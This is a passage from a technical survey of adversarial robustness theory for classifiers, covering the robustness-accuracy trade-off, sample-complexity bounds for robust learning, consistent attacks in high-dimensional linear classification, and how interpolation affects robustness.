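Their inputs have one strong feature and d weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, with p = 0.95 in their example. Each weak feature is a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy. Because η is small, each weak feature is only weakly correlated with the label.

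When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is centered 0.03 on the label's side of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, only 6% of each feature's standard deviation, moves that center to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the average's sign is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is right just 95% of the time, but no shift smaller than 1 can change its sign.

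With a million weak features, η = 0.003 gives the same accuracy, and shifting each feature by 0.006 reverses it. The signal per pixel shrank in the same way in the earlier example.

### Why nonlinear classifiers fail too

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a risk of at most δ has a robust accuracy (one minus the robust error) of at most

pδ/(1 − p)

against an attacker who can change every feature by 2η or more. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs is therefore right on at most 19% under attack, and one that is right on 96% keeps at most 76%.

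The proof uses a single attack, which shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label. After the attack, the weak features of class +1 have the distribution that those of class −1 had before, and vice versa. The proof then describes any classifier with two probabilities. Let A be the probability that, when x₁ and the weak features come from the same class, the classifier predicts the other class. Let B be the probability that, when they come from opposite classes, it predicts the class of x₁.

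Without an attack, the weak features always come from the right class and x₁ is right with probability p, so the risk is pA + (1 − p)B. Under attack, the weak features always come from the wrong class, so the classifier is right with probability pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least ½, this probability is at most p/(1 − p) times the risk without an attack.

When x₁ and the weak features disagree, the classifier cannot distinguish an input where x₁ is wrong from one where an attacker has shifted the weak features. To be very accurate on unaltered inputs, it has to follow the weak features in these cases. Under attack, it therefore ignores x₁ when the two disagree, even though x₁ is right in 95% of inputs.

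The argument doesn't depend on the form of the classifier or on how much data it learned from, so it applies equally to a deep network. The same shift fools every accurate classifier, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead explained the transfer by the networks' resemblance to a linear classifier.

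Linearity can't be the cause of the vulnerability here, because the best classifiers for this task are linear. The most accurate one adds a multiple of x₁ to the sum of the weak features and misclassifies about 0.05% of inputs. The most robust one uses only the sign of x₁. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.03 can give the weak features the same distribution in both classes. Only x₁ then distinguishes the classes, so no classifier, linear or not, can exceed 95% accuracy. The sign of x₁ achieves that 95% against every attack that changes each feature by less than 1.

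The training objective determines which of these classifiers we get. For η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a soft-margin SVM with a weight vector of length 1 is more than 99% accurate without an attack and less than 1% accurate under attack. Training on worst-case perturbations instead puts all the weight on x₁, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin and the attacker subtracts at least 2η.

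### In what sense the shift is small

A shift of 0.06 in each of 10,000 features has a Euclidean length of 0.06 × 100 = 6. The class means of the weak features are also 6 apart, so the attacker moves the input the whole way from one class to the other.

The shift is still small by other measures. A typical input has a length of about 100, and two random inputs of opposite classes lie about 141 apart. But an observer who knew the distribution exactly would give odds of more than three million to one that a typical shifted input belongs to the other class. Calling the shifted input an adversarial example makes sense if x₁ stands for something people see, such as the shape of an object, and the weak features stand for faint patterns that people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues have roughly this interpretation in mind, though the mathematics does not require it.

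Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the norm. The table gives the share of inputs that each of three linear classifiers labels correctly, using the numbers above.

| Classifier | No attack | Change of 0.06 per feature | l2 perturbation of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 97.7% |
| Nearest-centroid classifier | 99.94% | 0.3% | 98.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |

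Under the l2 norm, the "robust" feature x₁ is the fragile one. A perturbation of length 1 can set x₁ to zero, but spread over 10,000 weak features it changes each by only 0.01. The nearest-centroid classifier is both accurate and hard to fool with l2 perturbations. In this model, accuracy and robustness conflict only under the l-infinity norm, or under l2 perturbations long enough to make any classifier useless.

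### Images from a smooth generator

The weak-feature theorem concerns one artificial distribution. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* proves a limit on robustness for a much larger family of distributions, in which a generator turns a random vector z into an image. The vector has d independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1. The generator has to be smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt for some constant L. The theorem covers any classifier that doesn't give the same label to more than half of the images.

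Under these assumptions, the share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size η or less is at least

1 − 1.25 exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. This follows from the half-space property of normal distributions that Dobriban and colleagues used. No matter how the classifier divides the space of vectors z, most vectors lie within a distance of 2 of a boundary, while their typical length is about √d. If L = 1, d = 100 and the images are scaled to have the same typical length as the vectors, a perturbation of 20% of an image's length is enough to change the classification of 83% of the images. With d = 10,000, a perturbation of 2% is enough.

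The most robust classifiers in this setting have flat boundaries in the space of z. Since generators are usually very nonlinear, these classifiers are generally nonlinear in the pixels.

How informative the limit is for real images depends on the generator. For photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the researchers trained a generator with d = 100 and calculated that, for a quarter of the images, some perturbation of at most 0.36 times the typical image length must change the label. For their most accurate network, a perturbation about 26 times smaller (0.014) was enough, so the limit leaves nearly all of that network's weakness unexplained. They think the limit is too high because the estimate of the generator's smoothness is too cautious.

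The theorem also counts every change of label, including changes that turn an image into a genuine member of another class. If people are immune to small perturbations, the theorem implies, as the researchers themselves conclude, that no smooth generator with a very large d can describe natural images. The theorem therefore constrains models of images as much as it constrains classifiers.

### The trade-off on digits and photographs

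To see whether the weak-feature model resembles real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. Adversarial training against changes of 0.2 per pixel gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, as the model predicts. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

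On the training digits, the attack reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 98.4% to 13.7% and the adversarially trained classifier's from 94.1% to 76.1%. The test figures are less reliable. The adversarially trained classifier's reported accuracy is 70.05% on the unaltered digits and 74.65% on the attacked ones, but a worst-case attack on the same digits cannot raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave them unaltered.

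Deep networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, training against changes of 8/255 per pixel raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 classifiers for ImageNet photographs and reports that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. Neither result shows that the loss is unavoidable. When training images were scarce, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

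Tsipras and colleagues wrote in their ICLR abstract that an inherent tension between robustness and accuracy "exists", but they softened this to "may exist" in the later revision of the paper.

### Robust classifiers that are not simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly, but that they have to be more complex than classifiers that are only accurate. He constructs tasks on which this is provably true.

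In the first task, each of the n coordinates is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With n = 22,500, the sign of the sum is right about 99.87% of the time, like the average of the weak features in the earlier model. The sum is typically only about 450 from zero, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by ½ can move it by 11,250 and reverse the prediction. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier's error under such attacks stays above a fixed level, however large n is. Using fewer coordinates helps against the attacker but lowers accuracy, and a classifier that uses only one is right 51% of the time.

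A slightly more complex, nonlinear classifier avoids the problem, as the quadratic classifier did for vertical and horizontal lines. The new classifier rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so attacks of that size don't reduce its accuracy.

Rounding would not protect a classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Their weak features can take any value, so a shifted input looks like an ordinary input of the other class. In Nakkiran's task, a shifted input has coordinates such as 0.5, which no real input has, so a classifier can recognise them and correct them by rounding. Both tasks have thousands of weak features, and linear classifiers that rely on them are vulnerable in both.

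Nakkiran concedes that rounding is a trick specific to binary inputs. In his second task, the label is a complicated function of n random bits, and an extra coordinate encodes the label as a very small number. A simple classifier that reads only that coordinate is perfectly accurate, but a small perturbation can erase the label from it. A robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits, which for some functions takes time exponential in n. He admits that functions this hard are unlikely to arise in nature.

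Evidence from networks is mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models were more robust to four attacks that use the network's gradients, which fits Nakkiran's proposal. But simpler models could be more robust to an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

### Whether the classes of real images overlap

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent for images, because images of different classes lie far apart. In four datasets, they measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, and compared the smallest such distance with the size of the usual attacks.

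| Collection | Usual attack, per pixel | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the size of the attack. Yang and colleagues prove that when this holds for all possible inputs, a perfect classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member, like the nearest-image rule for the airplanes and automobiles.

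They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the weak-feature distribution violates this condition, since normal variables can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. They add that the theorem requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the means of a weak feature, and that usual attacks are much smaller than the separation they measured. But that separation is the distance between the closest pair of whole images, not between the averages of a single feature.

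The measurement also can't distinguish images from the weak-feature model. If 60,000 training inputs were drawn from that model with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes would be more than 4 apart in the l-infinity norm, because at least one of the many noisy features nearly always differs a lot between two inputs. That distance is over 60 times the attack of 0.06, a wider margin than in any row of the table. Yet no classifier is both very accurate and robust on new inputs from the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution, and their conclusion depends on assuming that the collected images represent it well.

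For images, the better argument that a robust rule exists is human vision, which Nakkiran and many other researchers take as proof. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. On that view, a robust and fairly accurate rule exists, but the last few percentage points of accuracy may come from features that an attacker can erase.

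Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, with no restriction on the family of classifiers, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, where ε is the size of the attack. If the most accurate boundary is smooth enough, the distance is at most a constant times ε. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two results don't conflict. Morris and colleagues assume that the classes have continuous densities, which the two-valued strong feature rules out, and their guarantee is most useful for small attacks, which also do little harm in the weak-feature model. When each feature can change by only 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right on 97.7% of inputs.

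Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the loss on photographs comes from overfitting instead. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. If the networks were too simple to be robust, as Nakkiran proposes, they would probably fail on the training images too. Dropout, which reduces overfitting by disabling random parts of the network during training, raised robust accuracy for another training method from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly raised ordinary accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that learning a robust classifier can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate linear rule is easy to find.

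## A linear rule learned from limited data

Learning a robust classifier can require more data than learning an accurate one, even on a task where one linear classifier is both. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction. The designer knew the class means in the earlier Gaussian examples, but here the learner has to estimate them from N training examples.

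Each input has d coordinates. Its mean is θ in class +1 and −θ in class −1, and each coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The simplest learner takes a single training example x with label y and uses w = y·x as its weight vector. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this classifier has a classification error of at most 1%. This works even though w is mostly noise, because the noise in a new input is independent of the noise in w. In many dimensions, the two noise vectors are therefore nearly at right angles and add little to the score.

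Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1, and σ = 6. The margin y·f(x) of a new input then averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the risk is about 0.3%. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.25 can lower the margin by 0.25 times the l1 norm of w. The entries of w have an average absolute value of 4.9, almost all of it due to noise, so the attack lowers every margin by about 12,100, which is more than the average margin.

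Averaging y·x over several training examples reduces the noise in the weights. The same calculation gives these errors:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Risk | Robust error at 0.25 per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.0002% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.3 | practically zero | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 1 | practically zero | practically zero |

The noise in each averaged weight has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For the classifier to be robust, this standard deviation has to be below a level that depends on the attack but not on the number of coordinates, d. If σ grows as d^(1/4), N has to grow as √d. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 60, training on one example gives an error of 0.3% without an attack, but it takes about 170 examples to bring the robust error below 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for changes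 of ε per coordinate, when ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough.

### Why a better learner does not help

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, whether or not its classifiers are linear. If N is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

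The proof treats θ as random, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. After N examples, the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ is again normal, centred on

θ̄ = (N/(N + σ²)) × (the average of y·x over the training examples).

Given the training data, a new input of class +1 is therefore normally distributed around θ̄, and one of class −1 around −θ̄, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts θ̄ from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so any classifier built from the training data is wrong half the time on average.

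The attacker can do this whenever no entry of θ̄ is larger than ε. The entries have a typical size of √(N/(N + σ²)), and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times as big, which is why the bound contains a logarithm. With one example, d = 10,000 and σ = 6, the largest entry is about 0.65, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by that much defeats every learner. A classifier that used θ itself would still make almost no errors under the same attack, because its margins would average eight standard deviations above zero.

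The shift θ̄ depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on new inputs and on classifiers from different learning algorithms. Adversarial examples transfer in this task because all learners lack the same information about θ.

### Inputs that are only ever +1 or −1

In a second task from the same paper, each coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. Learning a robust one takes at least a constant times ε²d/log d examples, and once ε exceeds 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

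A nonlinear classifier avoids both problems by rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before applying the weights, as in Nakkiran's similar task. With weights learned from a single example, it withstands any change smaller than 1 in each coordinate. Limited data makes every classifier vulnerable in the Gaussian task, but in the binary task the vulnerability comes from using only linear classifiers.

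Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on real images. On MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, a network with a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 photographs. An adversarially trained network overfitted on CIFAR-10, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, and was only 47% accurate on test images under attack. On a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These results fit the idea that robustness needs more data, though they can't show how much would be enough for photographs.

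Some of the extra data may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts, one measuring ordinary accuracy and the other measuring whether predictions change under perturbation. The second part doesn't involve the true labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled inputs. The paper proves that for the Gaussian task, with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning needs almost as few labels as ordinary learning.

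However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that more training data can widen the performance gap between robust and ordinary models.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

A learned linear classifier can also be vulnerable when the true rule is linear and the labels contain no errors. Some of this vulnerability is inherent in the task, because a small perturbation can change the true class of an input close to the true boundary. The rest comes from the difference between the learned rule and the true one. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates the two parts.

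Let w* be the true weight vector and ŵ the learned one, with no constant term in either rule. A perturbation δ of size at most ε is a consistent attack on x if it changes the label that ŵ gives and leaves the true score unchanged, so that w*·(x + δ) = w*·x. Any other perturbation that flips the learned label is inconsistent. Vilucchio and colleagues compare three measures:

- The robust error is the usual one and allows every perturbation of size ε.
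- The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. It includes inputs that the classifier mislabels without any attack.
- The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly at first and a consistent attack turns into errors.

The consistent boundary error plus the risk equals the consistent robust error, which is never larger than the ordinary robust error.

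For l2 perturbations, the condition for a consistent attack takes a few lines to derive. Split ŵ into a multiple of w* and a remainder ŵ⊥ at right angles to w*. Since a consistent δ satisfies w*·δ = 0, the change in the learned score is ŵ·δ = ŵ⊥·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ in size, and δ reaches that limit by pointing along ŵ⊥ or directly against it. To bring the score to zero, the change has to cancel ŵ·x. A consistent attack of size ε therefore exists exactly when

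ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|

(at equality, the perturbed input lands on the boundary itself).

Let φ be the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. Dividing by ‖ŵ‖₂ shows that the attack can succeed only if the input lies within ε·sin φ of the learned boundary. A consistent attacker with a budget of ε is therefore as powerful as an unrestricted attacker with a budget of ε·sin φ. When φ is 8 degrees, the restriction reduces the effective budget to about a seventh of ε.

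For other norms, the smallest dual norm of ŵ − cw* over all scalars c replaces the length of ŵ⊥. In every norm, the learner can reduce consistent attacks by bringing ŵ closer to the direction of w* or by keeping the dual norm of ŵ small relative to the scores, as dual-norm penalties do.

### Gaussian inputs of length one

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and each coordinate has mean zero and variance 1/d, so that the length of an input is close to 1. The learned score is then normal with standard deviation ‖ŵ‖₂/√d, and the share of inputs open to a consistent l2 attack is

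2Φ(ε√d · sin φ) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Call the cosine of φ the alignment. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and an alignment of 0.9, the factor ε√d is 1.58 and sin φ is 0.436. Their product is 0.69, which gives a share of 51%.

The table adds the three error measures, worked out from the same Gaussian model.

| | d = 1,000, alignment 0.9 | d = 1,000, alignment 0.99 | d = 100,000, alignment 0.99 |
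|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 14% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Inputs open to a consistent attack | 51% | 18% | 97% |
| Consistent boundary error | 37% | 13% | 93% |
| Consistent robust error | 52% | 18% | 97% |
| Robust error | 89% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| Robust error of the true rule | 89% | 89% | nearly 100% |

In the last column, a classifier that labels more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly is open to consistent attack on almost all of them. The last row shows why. An input's length of 1 is spread over d directions, only one of which matters to the true rule, so its distance from the true boundary is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.032 for 1,000 coordinates and 0.003 for 100,000. A perturbation of 0.05 is longer than that, so it can move most inputs across even the true boundary.

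The two classes are halves of one Gaussian cloud with no gap between them. Their means are about 1.6/√d apart, where d is the number of coordinates, while two inputs of opposite classes typically lie 1.4 apart. For d = 1,000, the means are 0.05 apart, and the bound of Fawzi and colleagues implies that inputs lie on average at most 0.025 from the boundary of any error-free linear classifier. Error-free nonlinear classifiers cannot exceed this average here either, because they must have essentially the same boundary as the true rule.

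So most of the robust error in the table comes from the task. The true rule has zero error under the consistent measures, as it does under the strict definition of an adversarial example.

The share rises from 18% to 97% because ε stays fixed while the typical distance to the true boundary shrinks as 1/√d. If ε shrank at the same rate, the share would stay at 18% for every d. Vilucchio and colleagues scale ε this way in their high-dimensional calculations, because otherwise nearly every label would flip in the limit.

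Keeping the true score constant is stricter than keeping the true label, because an attacker who only has to preserve the label can also move an input towards the true boundary, as long as it doesn't cross. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that the consistent errors are therefore lower bounds on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause.

### How far data and training can help

More training data brings the learned weights closer to the true ones, but no finite amount aligns them perfectly if the true weights can take any value. Vilucchio and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even the best possible estimator's risk falls only in proportion to d/N. In the 100,000-coordinate example, cutting the share of inputs open to consistent attack from 97% to 10% requires reducing the angle between the learned and true weights from 8.1 degrees to about 0.46. This means lowering the risk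 from 4.5% to 0.25%, which at this rate takes about 18 times as many examples. If the true weights are sparse or come from a discrete set, a learner may recover them exactly with enough data, and consistent attacks then disappear.

The variance of the inputs also affects vulnerability. Vilucchio and colleagues consider data whose variance in the i-th direction falls as a power of i, with the true weights along the direction of largest variance. They compare two classifiers that both have an alignment of 0.5. One puts the rest of its weight on the next ten directions, and the other spreads it over the remaining directions, where the inputs vary little. The second is more vulnerable, for the same reason as the tilted boundaries on the half-black images. If the variance falls as 1/i and d = 1,024, then by their formula the second classifier's extra vulnerability is equivalent to facing perturbations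 about 26% longer.

Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact formulas for the errors of trained linear classifiers in the limit where the number of training examples N and the number of coordinates d grow together at a fixed ratio. They assume that inputs have equal variance in every direction and that the true rule is linear. The training objective may include a penalty on large weights, worst-case perturbations of the training inputs, or both. After ordinary training with a very weak penalty and as many examples as coordinates, an l2 perturbation of about 1/√d was enough to flip half of the predicted labels. Simulations with only 500 coordinates matched the formulas well.

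All three errors fell steadily as the ratio N/d rose. With little data, the consistent robust error was as large as the ordinary one, but it fell faster. This makes sense because more data can remove the misalignment but can't move the true boundary away from the inputs. At the scaling used to compare norms, l2 attacks did more damage than l-infinity attacks.

We can't tell from these curves how much of the improvement comes from training on perturbed inputs. The main text describes them as results of robust training, the figure's caption describes them as results of optimally regularised ordinary training, and the appendix describes tuning both the weight penalty and the size of the training perturbations.

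### More features than the rule needs

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs. To study this case, Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-space model, in which the true linear rule acts on d hidden coordinates z and the learner sees p features. When p is at least d, the first d features are the hidden coordinates plus noise, and the remaining p − d are pure noise. When p is smaller than d, the learner sees noisy versions of only p of the hidden coordinates. Earlier theoretical work shows that, in the high-dimensional limit, this simple model behaves like a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values.

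The attacker changes the hidden coordinates while keeping the true score constant, so it cannot exploit weight on a pure-noise feature. That weight does make the learned scores vary more, which leaves fewer inputs with scores close enough to zero to flip. Placing weight on useless features can therefore make a classifier harder to attack, although it also adds noise to the predictions.

Vilucchio and colleagues first tuned the weight penalty and the l-infinity training perturbations for each setting. More training examples reduced all three errors, but the best number of features depended on the amount of data.

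As p grew relative to N over a moderate range, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. The consistent robust error fell, and it fell faster when the learner had more data. This error is the sum of the risk and the consistent boundary error, so it fell because ordinary accuracy improved.

The trends reverse when p/N grows without limit while N/d stays fixed. For logistic regression and l2 perturbations, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls. The boundary error falls because the alignment goes to zero, so the classifier approaches random guessing and gives fewer correct answers that an attacker could change. Subtracting their formula for the boundary error from their formula for the robust error confirms that the risk itself rises.

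They checked the moderate-range results on a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. With 1,000 hidden coordinates, the network's robust error and consistent boundary error rose as the number of features, p, increased from 1,000 to 16,000, while its consistent robust error fell.

They also used images of handwritten 0s and 1s and of sandals and ankle boots. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. But the labels came from a linear rule fitted to random features of the images. Because that rule was unrealistic, the test gives little evidence about real classification tasks, even though the inputs were realistic.

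### Fitting the training data exactly

A linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit every example exactly, which is called interpolating the data. Earlier work on ordinary accuracy had suggested that very large models hardly need a weight penalty. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a penalty can still improve robustness, even if every training label is correct.

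Their first case is linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the true weight vector has length 1. Let A be the error of the learned weight vector along the true direction and B the length of its component at right angles to that direction. Under consistent l2 perturbations of length ε, the expected squared error is

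A² + (1 + ε²)B² + ε√(8/π) · B√(A² + B²).

Without an attack, A and B contribute equally to the error. Under attack, B contributes more, because a consistent attacker can exploit only the perpendicular component. A weight penalty shrinks B faster than it raises A. For example, if the penalty raises A from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers B from 0.5 to 0.4, the ordinary error rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the error under perturbations of length 0.4 falls from 0.77 to 0.73. The best penalty for robustness is therefore above zero even when the best penalty for ordinary accuracy is zero, and the best penalty for robustness grows with the ratio of features to examples.

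Donhauser and colleagues found the same for classification. They trained logistic regression on worst-case l-infinity perturbations of 1,000 examples with 8,000 coordinates each, where the true rule used only one coordinate. Adding a weight penalty gave a lower risk and a lower robust error than fitting every perturbed example.

The researchers suggest that the unpenalised classifier spreads its weight over too many coordinates. It maximises the smallest margin among the training examples, and in high dimensions the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so keeping all of them away from the boundary requires weight in many directions. This raises the l1 norm relative to the l2 norm, which helps an l-infinity attacker. Simulations support this explanation, but the researchers offer it as a conjecture.

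Perturbing the training inputs by 0.1 per coordinate pushes about 8% of them across the true boundary, which in effect gives them wrong labels. To rule this out as the reason the penalty helps, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training using only perturbations that don't cross the true boundary, and the penalty still helped.

Deliberately flipping some training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust once it could no longer fit all the perturbed examples. A well-chosen penalty worked better, so the paper doesn't recommend adding wrong labels.

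In linear regression, whether extra features help against attacks depends on the attack's norm and on the scale of the inputs. In the journal version of their paper (2023), Ribeiro and Schön study the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. With N training examples, p independent features of variance 1 and noiseless outputs, this vector is about √(N/p) times as long as the true weight vector. With 100 examples and 10,000 features, it is a tenth as long, so an l2 attack of a given size can change the prediction only a tenth as much as it could with the true weights.

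The l1 norm doesn't shrink in the same way. In simulations it settled at about 0.8√N times the length of the true weight vector, so adding features gave no protection against l-infinity attacks. Ribeiro and Schön state the general result as a conjecture.

In this setting, the protection against l2 attacks also comes with poor predictions. The learned weights capture only about N/p of the squared length of the true ones, or 1% in the example, so the predictions are close to zero for every input, and this makes the model hard to attack.

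Dividing the features by √p to keep the length of an input constant makes the weights grow by the same factor. Their l1 norm then grows as √p while their l2 norm levels off, as in Ribeiro and Schön's task with many weak inputs. Simulations with 200 training examples and many noisy features that all depend on 20 hidden variables showed the same growing vulnerability to l-infinity attacks.

None of these results covers every method that fits the data exactly. Peng and Yang (2026) note in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that the theorems of Donhauser and colleagues leave open whether other interpolating methods could be more robust.
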